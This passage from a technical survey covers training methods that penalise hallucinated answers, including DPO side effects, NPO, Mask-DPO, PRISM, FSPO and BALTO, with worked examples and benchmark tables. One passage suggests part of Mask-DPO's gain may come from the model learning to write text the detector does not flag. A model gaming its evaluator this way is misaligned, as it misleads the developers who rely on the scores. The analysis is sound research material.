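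Negative examples may also help a model generalise. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the two halves of the DPO loss separately. The half that penalises rejected answers had no clear effect on the model's final behaviour on prompts like those in training, but later in training it did affect behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. The paper suggests that this may be part of why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. Removing the penalty altogether could therefore also have side effects.

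### When the preferred answer loses too

The cancellation in the one-token example assumes that training changes only the last layer. Real training also changes the activations that feed into that layer, which can make the preferred answer less likely even when each answer is a single token. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this drop likelihood displacement. They trained small and medium-sized models by DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

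A small example shows how this can happen. Each token has an unembedding vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the current activation. Suppose these vectors are one-dimensional and measure negativity, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. To prefer "No" over "Never", a DPO step moves the activation in the direction of the difference between their vectors, $1 - 2 = -1$. With a step of size one, the logit of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but the activation has also moved away from negative answers and towards "Yes".

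Razin and colleagues derive the general rule for one-token answers. The preferred answer tends to lose more probability when its unembedding is similar to that of the rejected answer. Tokens gain most when their unembeddings align with the difference between those two unembeddings, and these tokens can be unrelated to the preferred answer or opposite in meaning. The displacement was harmless in some of their runs. For example, Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", moved probability from "Yes" to variants such as lowercase "yes".

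For longer answers they propose a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. If $H^+$ is the sum of the model's activations over the positions of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

Razin and colleagues tested the score on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The preferred answer's probability consistently fell more in subsets with higher scores, and it rose in those with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted the change in probability.

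The most serious damage appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt and trained models to prefer refusals. The models already refused often, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, and the models were trained to prefer one refusal over another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

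Corrections for hallucination often pair two nearly identical answers, such as one that gives an invented 11.4% fall in revenue and one that gives the true figure. Given the weak result for edit distance, such pairs are not necessarily harmful. They are still worth scoring with CHES before training, since it needs only one pass of the model over the data. A developer could drop the high-scoring pairs, but this would leave some errors uncorrected.

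A milder form of displacement occurs in GRPO. Ren compared standard GRPO with a version that ignored incorrect answers, using one training step on 40 mathematics questions with eight sampled answers each. For most questions, the model's confidence in its correct answers rose more when training ignored the incorrect ones. Many incorrect answers contain correct steps. One response to a question about odd primes below 30 listed all nine correctly but left out 29 when counting them and got eight, so GRPO penalised the correct list along with the miscount.

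Training only on correct answers did not improve the final model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% across five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% after standard GRPO. Weakening the penalty on tokens that resembled those in correct answers gave 41.9%. These differences are small, and most of the gain from 41.1% to 41.9% comes from one more correct answer on a 30-question test.

### How a step reaches other prompts

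The last layer alone is enough to show how shared weights carry a penalty to other prompts. It multiplies a weight matrix $W$ by the activation $h$ to produce the logits, $z = Wh$. If the penalised prompt has activation $h_u$, the step adds to $W$ the pattern of logit changes from before, multiplied by $h_u$. The logits of another prompt with activation $h_o$ then change by

$$\Delta z(o) = (h_u \cdot h_o)\,\big[-\eta\,(e_k - p_u)\big]$$

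where $e_k$ is a vector with 1 for the penalised token and 0 elsewhere, and $p_u$ contains the probabilities for the penalised prompt. The bracket is the same set of changes as in the one-prompt case, so the second prompt receives a scaled copy of a correction meant for the first. If the two activations are at right angles, the copy is zero. If they are similar, it is nearly full size.

Suppose that $h_u$ has length 1, that its inner product with the activation for "What is the capital of Belize?" is 0.8, and that the model answers this second question correctly 90% of the time:

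| Answer to "What is the capital of Belize?" | Before | After one step against "Belmopan" on the Toledo question | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belmopan (true) | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Belize City (false) | 0.080 | 0.114 | 0.815 |
| Punta Gorda (false) | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Dangriga (false) | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.018 |

These numbers are invented and the steps are large, but they show that a penalty can cause a new hallucination as well as the loss of a fact. The training never mentioned the capital of Belize, yet the model now gives "Belize City" as the capital because that was the second most likely answer to a different question.

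In a full network, every layer contributes to the transfer. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one step on another prompt as a product of three terms:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the push on the training prompt's logits. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much a weight change that moves the training prompt's logits also moves the second prompt's. In the last-layer example, it was $h_u \cdot h_o$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts the resulting logit changes into changes in log-probability, given the model's current answers to the second prompt. The formula is an approximation for small steps, and errors can build up over a long training run.

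The same mechanism can create hallucinations in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Ren tracked how likely a model was to answer one training question with the answer to another. This probability should not increase, but it rose throughout training, more slowly than that of the right answer. It rose because the model was learning both that answer for its own question and a similar style of answer for the question being asked. Ren hypothesises that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model reuses a phrase from one context in another where it doesn't belong.

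Abstention can presumably spread in the same way, since training a model to say "I don't know" about one obscure district also raises the probability of those words for neighbouring districts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the equation to over-refusal, a related problem in which models decline harmless requests. It analyses only the first token of the answer, on the grounds that this token largely determines whether the model refuses.

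A developer could in principle estimate these effects before training if $\mathcal{K}$ stayed roughly the same as the weights changed. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence from Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one training input on others remains fairly stable during fine-tuning. If so, prompts with the highest influence scores would be the natural choice for the held-out known facts.

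### Penalties that weaken as the error becomes rare

A plain penalty on $\log p_k$ never stops lowering $p_k$, because the logarithm has no minimum. As $p_k$ approaches zero, the push on the penalised logit approaches its full strength, $\eta$. Once "Dangriga" is rare and "Belmopan" has nearly all the probability, each further step with $\eta = 1$ divides the probability of "Dangriga" by about seven. A user would not notice a drop from one in a million to one in seven million, but each step still changes the weights, which affects other prompts.

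Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a loss designed for making models forget chosen training data, fades out instead. It keeps only the rejected half of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient equals that of the plain penalty multiplied by

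$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so the two losses begin with the same step. Once the rejected answer is a hundred times less likely, $w$ has fallen to 0.02 for $\beta = 1$ but only to 0.77 for $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore makes the loss behave almost like the plain penalty for a long time.

With $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, 100 steps of NPO on "Dangriga" would make that answer a few hundred times less likely, while 100 steps of the plain penalty would reduce its probability by a factor with more than 80 digits. The log-probability falls in proportion to the number of steps under the plain penalty, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO's 100 weakened steps add up to between three and four full-strength steps, which is still enough to reduce "Belize City" from 20% to roughly 2% and raise "Belmopan" to about 97%. The bound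 slows the squeezing but doesn't direct the probability to the correct answer.

Ordinary DPO has a brake as well. Its gradient shrinks as the model separates the preferred answer from the rejected one more clearly than the reference model did. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that this brake acts too late for rejected answers that are already fairly unlikely. Their method, Cooling-Weighted DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's term by

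$$w_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected answer, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is a chosen threshold and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. With a threshold of −3 and $\tau = 0.5$, an answer averaging −1 keeps 98% of its penalty and one averaging −5 keeps 2%. Unlike NPO, this weight depends on how unlikely the answer is now, not on how far it has fallen since training began. It therefore protects against answers like "Dangriga", which were rare from the start.

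Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles images and text. The table gives a caption-quality score on COCO, a set of photographs with descriptions, and accuracy on two general tests of image understanding:

| Training | COCO captions (CIDEr) | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2% | 84.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 136.5 | 71.8% | 86.2% |
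| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Cooling-Weighted DPO | 142.6 | 74.6% | 89.6% |

Ordinary DPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning on both accuracy tests, and the cooled version did better than either. These scores do not measure hallucination directly. The method also begins with a separate stage of supervised training on good and bad answers, though Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the cooling weight. They say the first stage keeps bad answers from becoming too unlikely, but the constraint they print keeps bad answers from becoming too likely.

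### Can errors be removed without losing breadth?

The side effects described so far come from particular losses and networks. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) examines whether any learning procedure could remove all errors and still produce everything that is correct. In its idealised setting, there is a countable list of possible "languages", each an infinite set of strings, and one of them, $K$, is the true one. Every string in $K$ counts as correct and every string outside it as a hallucination. The learner sees a growing, error-free random sample $S_n$ of $n$ strings from $K$ and must produce new strings from $K$.

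Writing $\text{supp}(G_n)$ for the set of all strings the trained generator can output, they define two requirements:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Consistency:}\quad & \Pr[\text{supp}(G_n) \subseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1\\
\text{Breadth:}\quad & \Pr[\text{supp}(G_n) \supseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1
\end{aligned}$$

A generator is consistent if it eventually outputs only correct new strings, and it has breadth if it can eventually output all of them. Kalavasis and colleagues call a lack of breadth mode collapse. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had earlier shown that consistency alone is possible for every countable list of languages. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most such lists, no generator in a large class can have both consistency and breadth. That class includes models that predict one token at a time.

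A generator learns from a growing sample of true statements, drawn from an endless numbered list in which at most one statement is false. After any finite sample, one of the statements it hasn't seen might be false, or they might all be true. If the whole list is true, the generator must at some point include every unseen statement to achieve breadth. But if statement 5,000 is false, consistency requires the generator to exclude it at some point, even though no example ever shows that it is false.

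The general argument is that a generator meeting both requirements would allow an observer to identify the true language, because its possible outputs and the training sample would together make up exactly $K$. Results from the 1960s and 1970s had already shown that correct examples alone do not allow this for most lists of languages. The argument is restricted to a certain class of generators because it requires a way to check whether a given string is a possible output.

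Consistency can require leaving out little. In the example, a generator could always omit the lowest-numbered statement it has not yet seen. If one statement is false, it eventually becomes the lowest unseen one and stays excluded. If all are true, the generator misses one true statement at a time, which fails the definition of breadth but would matter little to a user. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) works out which lists of languages permit generation under different notions of breadth.

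Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, measure breadth as the fraction of the true language that an algorithm produces. They cite a result by Kleinberg and Fan Wei that for every countable list of languages, an algorithm can produce at least half of the true language while making only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it isn't allowed to repeat the training examples, which can make up the other half. Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for one uncountable collection of languages, no algorithm can guarantee more than a vanishing fraction of the true language at any allowed rate of hallucination.

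Hallucination rates can mislead because they count repeated statements. A generator that repeats one true statement 99 times for every new falsehood has a hallucination rate of 1%, but nearly all its distinct outputs are false. A penalty that concentrates probability on a few safe answers could similarly lower the measured rate without making the rest of the model's output more accurate.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that consistency and breadth become achievable together for every countable list if the learner also sees strings labelled as outside $K$. In the example, the generator can include every statement until someone labels it false. The researchers take this as a sign that feedback after pretraining could reduce hallucination while limiting the loss of breadth, which is the aim of a targeted penalty.

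The theorem shows that negative examples can supply the missing information, given unlimited data and correct labels, but not that a training method will use that information well. Its setting has no prompts, no abstention and no measure of how likely each string is. A softmax gives every string a probability above zero, so without a rule that cuts off unlikely tokens, a language model fails the consistency requirement however rare its errors become. The idealised generator can delete one false string without changing the others, whereas the penalty on "Dangriga" also cut the probability of the correct answer from 8% to 5%.

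## Penalising only the erroneous tokens

A hallucination often takes up only a few words of a long and otherwise correct answer. On FinLLM-Eval, the financial test described earlier, Li and colleagues found that only 2.77% of the tokens in an average answer were wrong, but almost every group of eight answers contained an error. Penalising whole answers therefore also penalises a lot of correct text. Credit assignment means dividing a reward or penalty among the tokens of a response, and several training methods use it to confine the penalty to the wrong sentence, claim or token.

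### How a penalty on the whole answer reaches correct text

A 100-token answer might contain one false claim, in which four tokens are wrong (an invented percentage, for example) and eight are correct. Another 60 tokens belong to supported claims, and the remaining 28 are connecting words that state no fact. If this is the only faulty answer in a group of eight, GRPO gives all 100 tokens an advantage of −2.65, so 96% of the penalty falls on tokens that are not wrong.

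Some of this cancels out. The seven clean answers each have an advantage of +0.38, or about +2.65 in total. If the same correct sentence appears in all eight answers, the pushes on it roughly add up to zero.

The pushes do not cancel for features that tend to accompany errors, such as the number of claims. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 60% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims only 36% of the time. A reward for error-free answers therefore favours answers with fewer claims. This probably explains much of the loss of detail after GRPO on FinLLM-Eval.

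The penalty on a faulty answer also grows as such answers become rarer. If a share $p$ of the group is clean, a faulty answer has the advantage

$$A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

This is −0.38 when one answer in eight is clean, −1 when four are, and −2.65 when seven are. Li and colleagues point out that the penalty grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. A group of eight caps it at −2.65, but the model still receives the largest penalties when it has almost stopped making the error.

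### Masking sentences in preference pairs

DPO has the same problem on both sides of a pair. The preferred answer may contain false sentences, which training makes more likely, and the rejected answer usually contains true ones, which training makes less likely. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove both kinds of sentence from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{true in } y^+}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})} \;-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false in } y^-}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}\right]\right)$$

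Here $s_i$ is a sentence and $s_{<i}$ is the text before it. The masked sentences stay in $s_{<i}$, so the model may still learn to write a true sentence after a false one.

To build the pairs, Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of about 8,000 questions. They used a detector, ANAH-v2, to label every sentence, then paired the answers to each question that had the highest and lowest shares of acceptable sentences. The table shows the share of correct content after training. The first column uses ANAH-v2 scores, and the other two use FactScore, which splits a text into single facts and checks each one.

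| Training | ANAH test questions, scored by ANAH-v2 | Same questions, scored by FactScore | Biographies, scored by FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| DPO without masks | 68.4% | 23.4% | not reported |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

The masks add 9.1 points when ANAH-v2, the detector that labelled the training data, also scores the outputs, but only 2.1 points under FactScore. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from the model learning to write text that ANAH-v2 doesn't flag.

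The trained model also wrote fewer correct facts, which can't be seen from the percentages alone. In the biographies, the average number of false facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, even though the masks prevent a direct penalty on true sentences. FactTune, an earlier DPO method without masks, scored slightly lower, at 38.0%, but kept 15.9 correct facts.

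Effects on other skills were mixed. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.7% to 47.7%, while accuracy on GPQA, a set of science questions, rose from 26.8% to 31.8%. Scores on one other mathematics test and two programming tests each changed by less than 2.5 points. Gu and colleagues call the effects marginal, though five points on MATH is a noticeable loss. They don't report these scores for DPO without masks, so it is unclear from this experiment whether masking protected these skills.

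The source of the answers mattered as much as the masks. With pairs sampled from a different model, the ANAH-v2 score reached only 59.4%. This fits the earlier finding that penalties on answers the model rarely writes tend to have worse side effects. In another run, the model was given a reference document when writing the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. The score fell to 39.4%, below that of the untrained model. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between prompts caused the drop. Another possibility is that the preferred answers contained facts the model did not know without the document, and training on unknown facts can itself cause hallucination.

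Corrections also spread to neighbouring topics. Gu and colleagues used the model's activations to split the training topics into a half near the test topics and a half far from them. Training on the near half gave a score of 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the far half and 70.6% and 71.1% for two random halves. The spread was useful here because it reduced errors on topics absent from training.

For models that describe images, SENTINEL trains on preferences between individual sentences, and HSA-DPO (hallucination severity-aware DPO) gives a preference pair more weight when its hallucination is more severe.

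### Limiting confidence in unsupported training text

Supervised fine-tuning can teach hallucinations directly if the example answers contain unsupported statements. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, reduce the model's confidence in such statements without supplying corrected ones. They give each sentence of an example answer a risk score between 0 (well supported) and 1, and they mark the tokens that state facts. A sentence that depends on a riskier one takes over the higher score. They then add a penalty to the usual loss:

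$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_{\text{fact}}}\sum_t \alpha_t\,\big[-\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

In this formula, $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's own token, $N_{\text{fact}}$ is the number of fact tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The weight $\alpha_t$ equals the risk score $r$ if the token is the model's first choice and would remain so after a hypothetical reallocation. Otherwise it is zero. The reallocation multiplies the token's probability by $1-r$ and shares the probability removed among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities.

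Suppose the model gives the example's token 80% and the runner-up 10%. With a risk of 0.5, the reallocation leaves them at 40% and 30%, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.8, it leaves them at 16% and 42%, so the penalty does not apply. Xu and colleagues include this condition so that the penalty does not push the model towards a different continuation. Oddly, their formula can leave tokens in the riskiest sentences unpenalised, and it never penalises a token with a risk of 1.

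The penalty limits how confident the model becomes in the tokens it applies to. The ordinary loss raises the token's logit in proportion to $1-p_t$, and the penalty lowers it in proportion to $p_t$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a risk of 0.5 and one token in four stating a fact, the two effects cancel at a probability of about 83%, so the model still learns the unsupported statement but does not become nearly certain of it.

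Xu and colleagues tested the method on three base models, using chat questions with answers written by DeepSeek-V3. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with PRISM. The factual average covers a test of whether answers agree with a supplied text, plus two question sets that come with retrieved passages. The general average covers MMLU, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

| Model | Factual average | General average | MMLU alone |
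|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 → 74.5 | 75.4 → 77.1 | 76.2 → 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 → 75.7 | 73.9 → 77.8 | 78.2 → 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 → 72.9 | 47.3 → 48.0 | 50.7 → 47.7 |

All the averages rise, but within the general average, Llama-3.1-8B loses three points on MMLU. Qwen3-8B's gain comes mostly from instruction following, which rose from 45.7% to 61.9%, while its mathematics score fell by 2.4 points.

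Random variation may account for some of these differences. On Qwen3-4B, instruction following fell from 60.8% to 53.4% with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, which should be too weak to affect training much. It was 63.4% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 51.8% at 0.5, so the scores follow no clear trend. These swings are much larger than Qwen3-4B's half-point gain in the factual average.

### Reversing the advantage of a reasoning step

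Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only the final answer, so it also reinforces false steps that happen to lead to the right answer. Li and Ng (2025) suspect in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that this is one reason models trained for reasoning hallucinate more than comparable models. On TruthfulQA, for example, DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which had not gone through the same large-scale reasoning training.

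Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), splits the reasoning into sentences and checks each against passages from Wikipedia. A sentence gets a score $s$ of 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait" or "Aha". The reward for the whole response is 1 or 0 for the final answer plus the average of the sentence scores. FSPO computes the GRPO advantage $A$ from this reward and then adjusts it for every token in a sentence:

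$$\hat{A}_t = \begin{cases} s\,|A| & \text{if } s = 1 \text{ or } s = -1\\ A & \text{if } s = 0\end{cases}$$

Li and Ng's method gives tokens in supported sentences a positive advantage and tokens in contradicted sentences a negative one, regardless of the rest of the response. But the size of the advantage still depends on the whole response. A false sentence gets almost no penalty in a response of about average quality, and a large one in an unusually good or bad response. Li and Ng argue that the method always provides a training signal when a response contains a supported or contradicted sentence, but their formula gives no signal when every response in the group earns the same reward. The sentence scores make such ties less common. Neutral sentences, which score 0, keep the advantage of the whole response, so they are still rewarded or penalised for what the rest of the response contains.

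Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy on HaluEval, where the model picks the correct one of two answers, rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Accuracy on 500 problems from MATH rose from 35.7% to 75.5%, but the training data included mathematics, so this gain does not show that the factual penalty left mathematical ability intact. Better evidence comes from runs that varied the number of factual questions, in which accuracy on the mathematics problems was similar with 1,000 to 4,000 factual questions and lower with 8,000.

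Rewarding faithfulness at each step can also shorten the output considerably. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a related method, FaithRL, that trains small reasoning models this way. With Qwen3-1.7B, the FaithRL model generated about an eighth as many tokens as one trained with ordinary GRPO. The paper presents this as a gain in efficiency, which it may well be for reasoning that users never read. In a long answer meant for users, a reduction of that size would probably mean lost content.

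### Balancing the penalty within an answer

*BALTO*, by Li and colleagues, drops the whole-answer advantage and sets a value for each token directly. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question that comes with reference documents.
2. A second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, extracts every checkable claim from each answer and compares it with the documents.
3. For each false or unsupported claim, the second model marks the shortest stretch of text that makes it wrong. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", that is "11.4%". If it cannot isolate the error, the whole claim counts as wrong.
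4. A matching procedure converts the marked text into token positions. This gives $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims. All other tokens are neutral, including the correct words of a false claim.
5. Each token receives its advantage, and the usual clipped GRPO update follows.

The advantages are

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for a wrong token}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a token in a supported claim}\\ 0 & \text{for a neutral token}\end{cases}$$

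The answer from the start of this section has 4 wrong tokens and 60 tokens in supported claims. Each wrong token gets −1, and each supported token gets $4/60 \approx 0.067$. The penalties total −4 and the rewards +4, so the sum is zero. The next table compares this rule with the others, again assuming that the whole answer has a GRPO advantage of −2.65. The fixed-reward rule gives every supported token +1.

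| Rule | 4 wrong tokens | 8 correct tokens in the false claim | 60 tokens in supported claims | 28 other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.65 | −2.65 | −2.65 | −2.65 | −265 |
| FSPO | −2.65 | −2.65 | +2.65 | −2.65 | +53 |
| Fixed reward | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +56 |
| BALTO | −1 | 0 | +0.067 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed reward encourages the model to pad its answers with safe claims, because each one adds to the total. BALTO avoids this, and for the same reason it gives an error-free answer no advantage. A penalty without compensation would encourage the model to say less.

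Li and colleagues describe the effect as moving probability from hallucinated to supported content, which is only loosely true. A softmax divides probability among the candidates for one position, and the 60 rewarded tokens are at other positions, so the probability taken from "11.4%" may go to another invented figure. If the model writes the true figure in a second answer, BALTO reinforces it only if that answer contains an error elsewhere, because every advantage is zero in a completely correct answer.

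Updates can also be large even though the values total zero. Li and colleagues state that all the values lie between −1 and 1, but this assumes that there are at least as many supported tokens as wrong ones. With 60 wrong tokens and 4 supported ones, each supported token would get +15. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the raw updates vary less than GRPO's if four times the mean square of $N^-$ is smaller than the number of tokens in the answer. An answer of 100 tokens with 4 wrong ones meets this condition ($64 < 100$), but one of 400 tokens with 11 wrong ones, about the average rate on FinLLM-Eval, does not ($484 > 400$). The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On RAGTruth, a collection of tasks with reference documents, the mean gradient size was 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for GRPO with whole-answer rewards.

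### Results on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained and tested on three sets of questions with documents: ConFiQA, RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. ConFiQA's documents are designed to contradict known facts, and the model should follow the documents. Each cell gives the share of answers without errors, the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer (informativeness), and their product (the Q-Score). One GRPO run rewards only error-free answers, and the other rewards the proportion of correct claims.

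| Model and training | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B**, untrained | 34.6 / – / 34.6 | 40.4 / – / 40.4 | 68.2 / – / 68.2 |
| GRPO, error-free answers | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 |
| GRPO, proportion correct | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 |
| FSPO | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 |
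| BALTO | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 |
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 57.1 / – / 57.1 | 62.2 / – / 62.2 | 80.3 / – / 80.3 |
| GRPO, error-free answers | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 |
| GRPO, proportion correct | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 |
| FSPO | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 |
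| BALTO | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 |

BALTO produces the largest number of error-free answers in every setting and has the highest Q-Score of the trained models. Part of its improvement over the all-or-nothing GRPO reward comes from giving partial credit rather than from penalising specific tokens. Rewarding the proportion of correct claims, still with a single score for the whole answer, raises the Q-Score of Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval from 35.3 to 46.9, and BALTO adds another 6.7 points. With Llama-3.1-8B on the same test, BALTO leads the next-best method by only 1.1 points.

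Li and colleagues also tried DPO on pairs in which the rejected answer came from the model and the preferred answer was a lightly corrected version of it, so the two differed mainly in the error. On RAGTruth, the share of error-free answers rose from 40.4% to 52.4%, but only 11.6% of answers kept as many claims as before. Training therefore affected more than the errors, even though the paired answers differed in little else.

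### How much of the original behaviour survives

BALTO's informativeness on FinLLM-Eval was 57.9% with Qwen3-8B and 42.1% with Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B had a higher Q-Score, the paper's combined measure, without BALTO training than with it on two of the three benchmarks. The scores were 62.2 against 53.3 on RAGTruth and 57.1 against 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval.

The comparison favours the untrained model, which is its own reference and so gets full marks for informativeness. If a model answers the same question twice with random sampling, the second answer has at least as many claims as the first in half of all cases, plus half of the ties. A resampled, unchanged model could therefore score around 60%. On that assumption, the untrained Qwen3-4B would have Q-Scores of about 37 and 34, below BALTO's, and 57.9% may reflect little or no loss of content. A figure below 50%, such as the 42.1% for the smaller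 model, is better evidence that answers have become less detailed. Li and colleagues could measure an unchanged model's score directly by scoring a second set of answers from the untrained model.

BALTO also does well on most other measures of answer quality. On MT-RAG, a set of conversations with documents, overlap with the reference answers rose on all four measures, including recall, which went from 44.7% to 47.4%. When DeepSeek-V3.2 compared answers from the Qwen3-8B runs, it chose BALTO's competitors less than half the time. For Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, however, in 57.7% of comparisons it chose the GRPO run that rewarded the proportion of correct claims.

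All of these tests involve documents. Li and colleagues report no test of general knowledge, mathematics, programming or safety in the paper or its appendices. They do report that by the end of training on RAGTruth, about 12% of the model's stored parameter values had changed with BALTO and 17% with GRPO, and they infer that BALTO poses less risk to general performance. This is weak evidence, because changing even one weight matrix can alter answers to unrelated prompts. The gap is more serious for ConFiQA, where training rewards a model for repeating a document's false statement over a fact it knows, and nobody checked whether the model still gave the true fact when no document was present.

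### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues changed one part of BALTO at a time and trained Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval again:

| Change | Error-free answers | Informativeness | Q-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| Penalise the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Halve the reward for supported tokens | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
| Double the reward | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
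| Remove the reward | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Fixed reward of 0.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed reward of 1 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Miss 20% of wrong tokens | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| Mislabel 20% of supported tokens as wrong | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

Penalising a whole claim instead of only its erroneous part lowered the Q-Score by 15 points, and both components fell. This is the clearest evidence that precision within a sentence matters, and it suggests that sentence-level methods such as Mask-DPO and FSPO perform worse because they penalise the correct words around an error. The penalty also needs to be paired with a reward for supported tokens. Without that reward, the Q-Score dropped to 28.2, below the untrained model's 34.6, even though the penalty fell on exactly the same wrong tokens. Large fixed rewards, by contrast, produced detailed answers with many more errors.

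In the last two rows, flagging 20% of the supported tokens does far more harm than missing 20% of the wrong ones, but it also affects many more tokens. In the answer with 4 wrong and 60 supported tokens, missing 20% of the wrong ones leaves less than one token unpenalised on average. Mislabelling 20% of the supported ones penalises 12 correct tokens, so three quarters of the penalised tokens are correct. The experiment shows that a detector must rarely flag correct text because there is so much more of it, but it does not show that one false alarm does more damage than one missed error.

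### Errors in the detector

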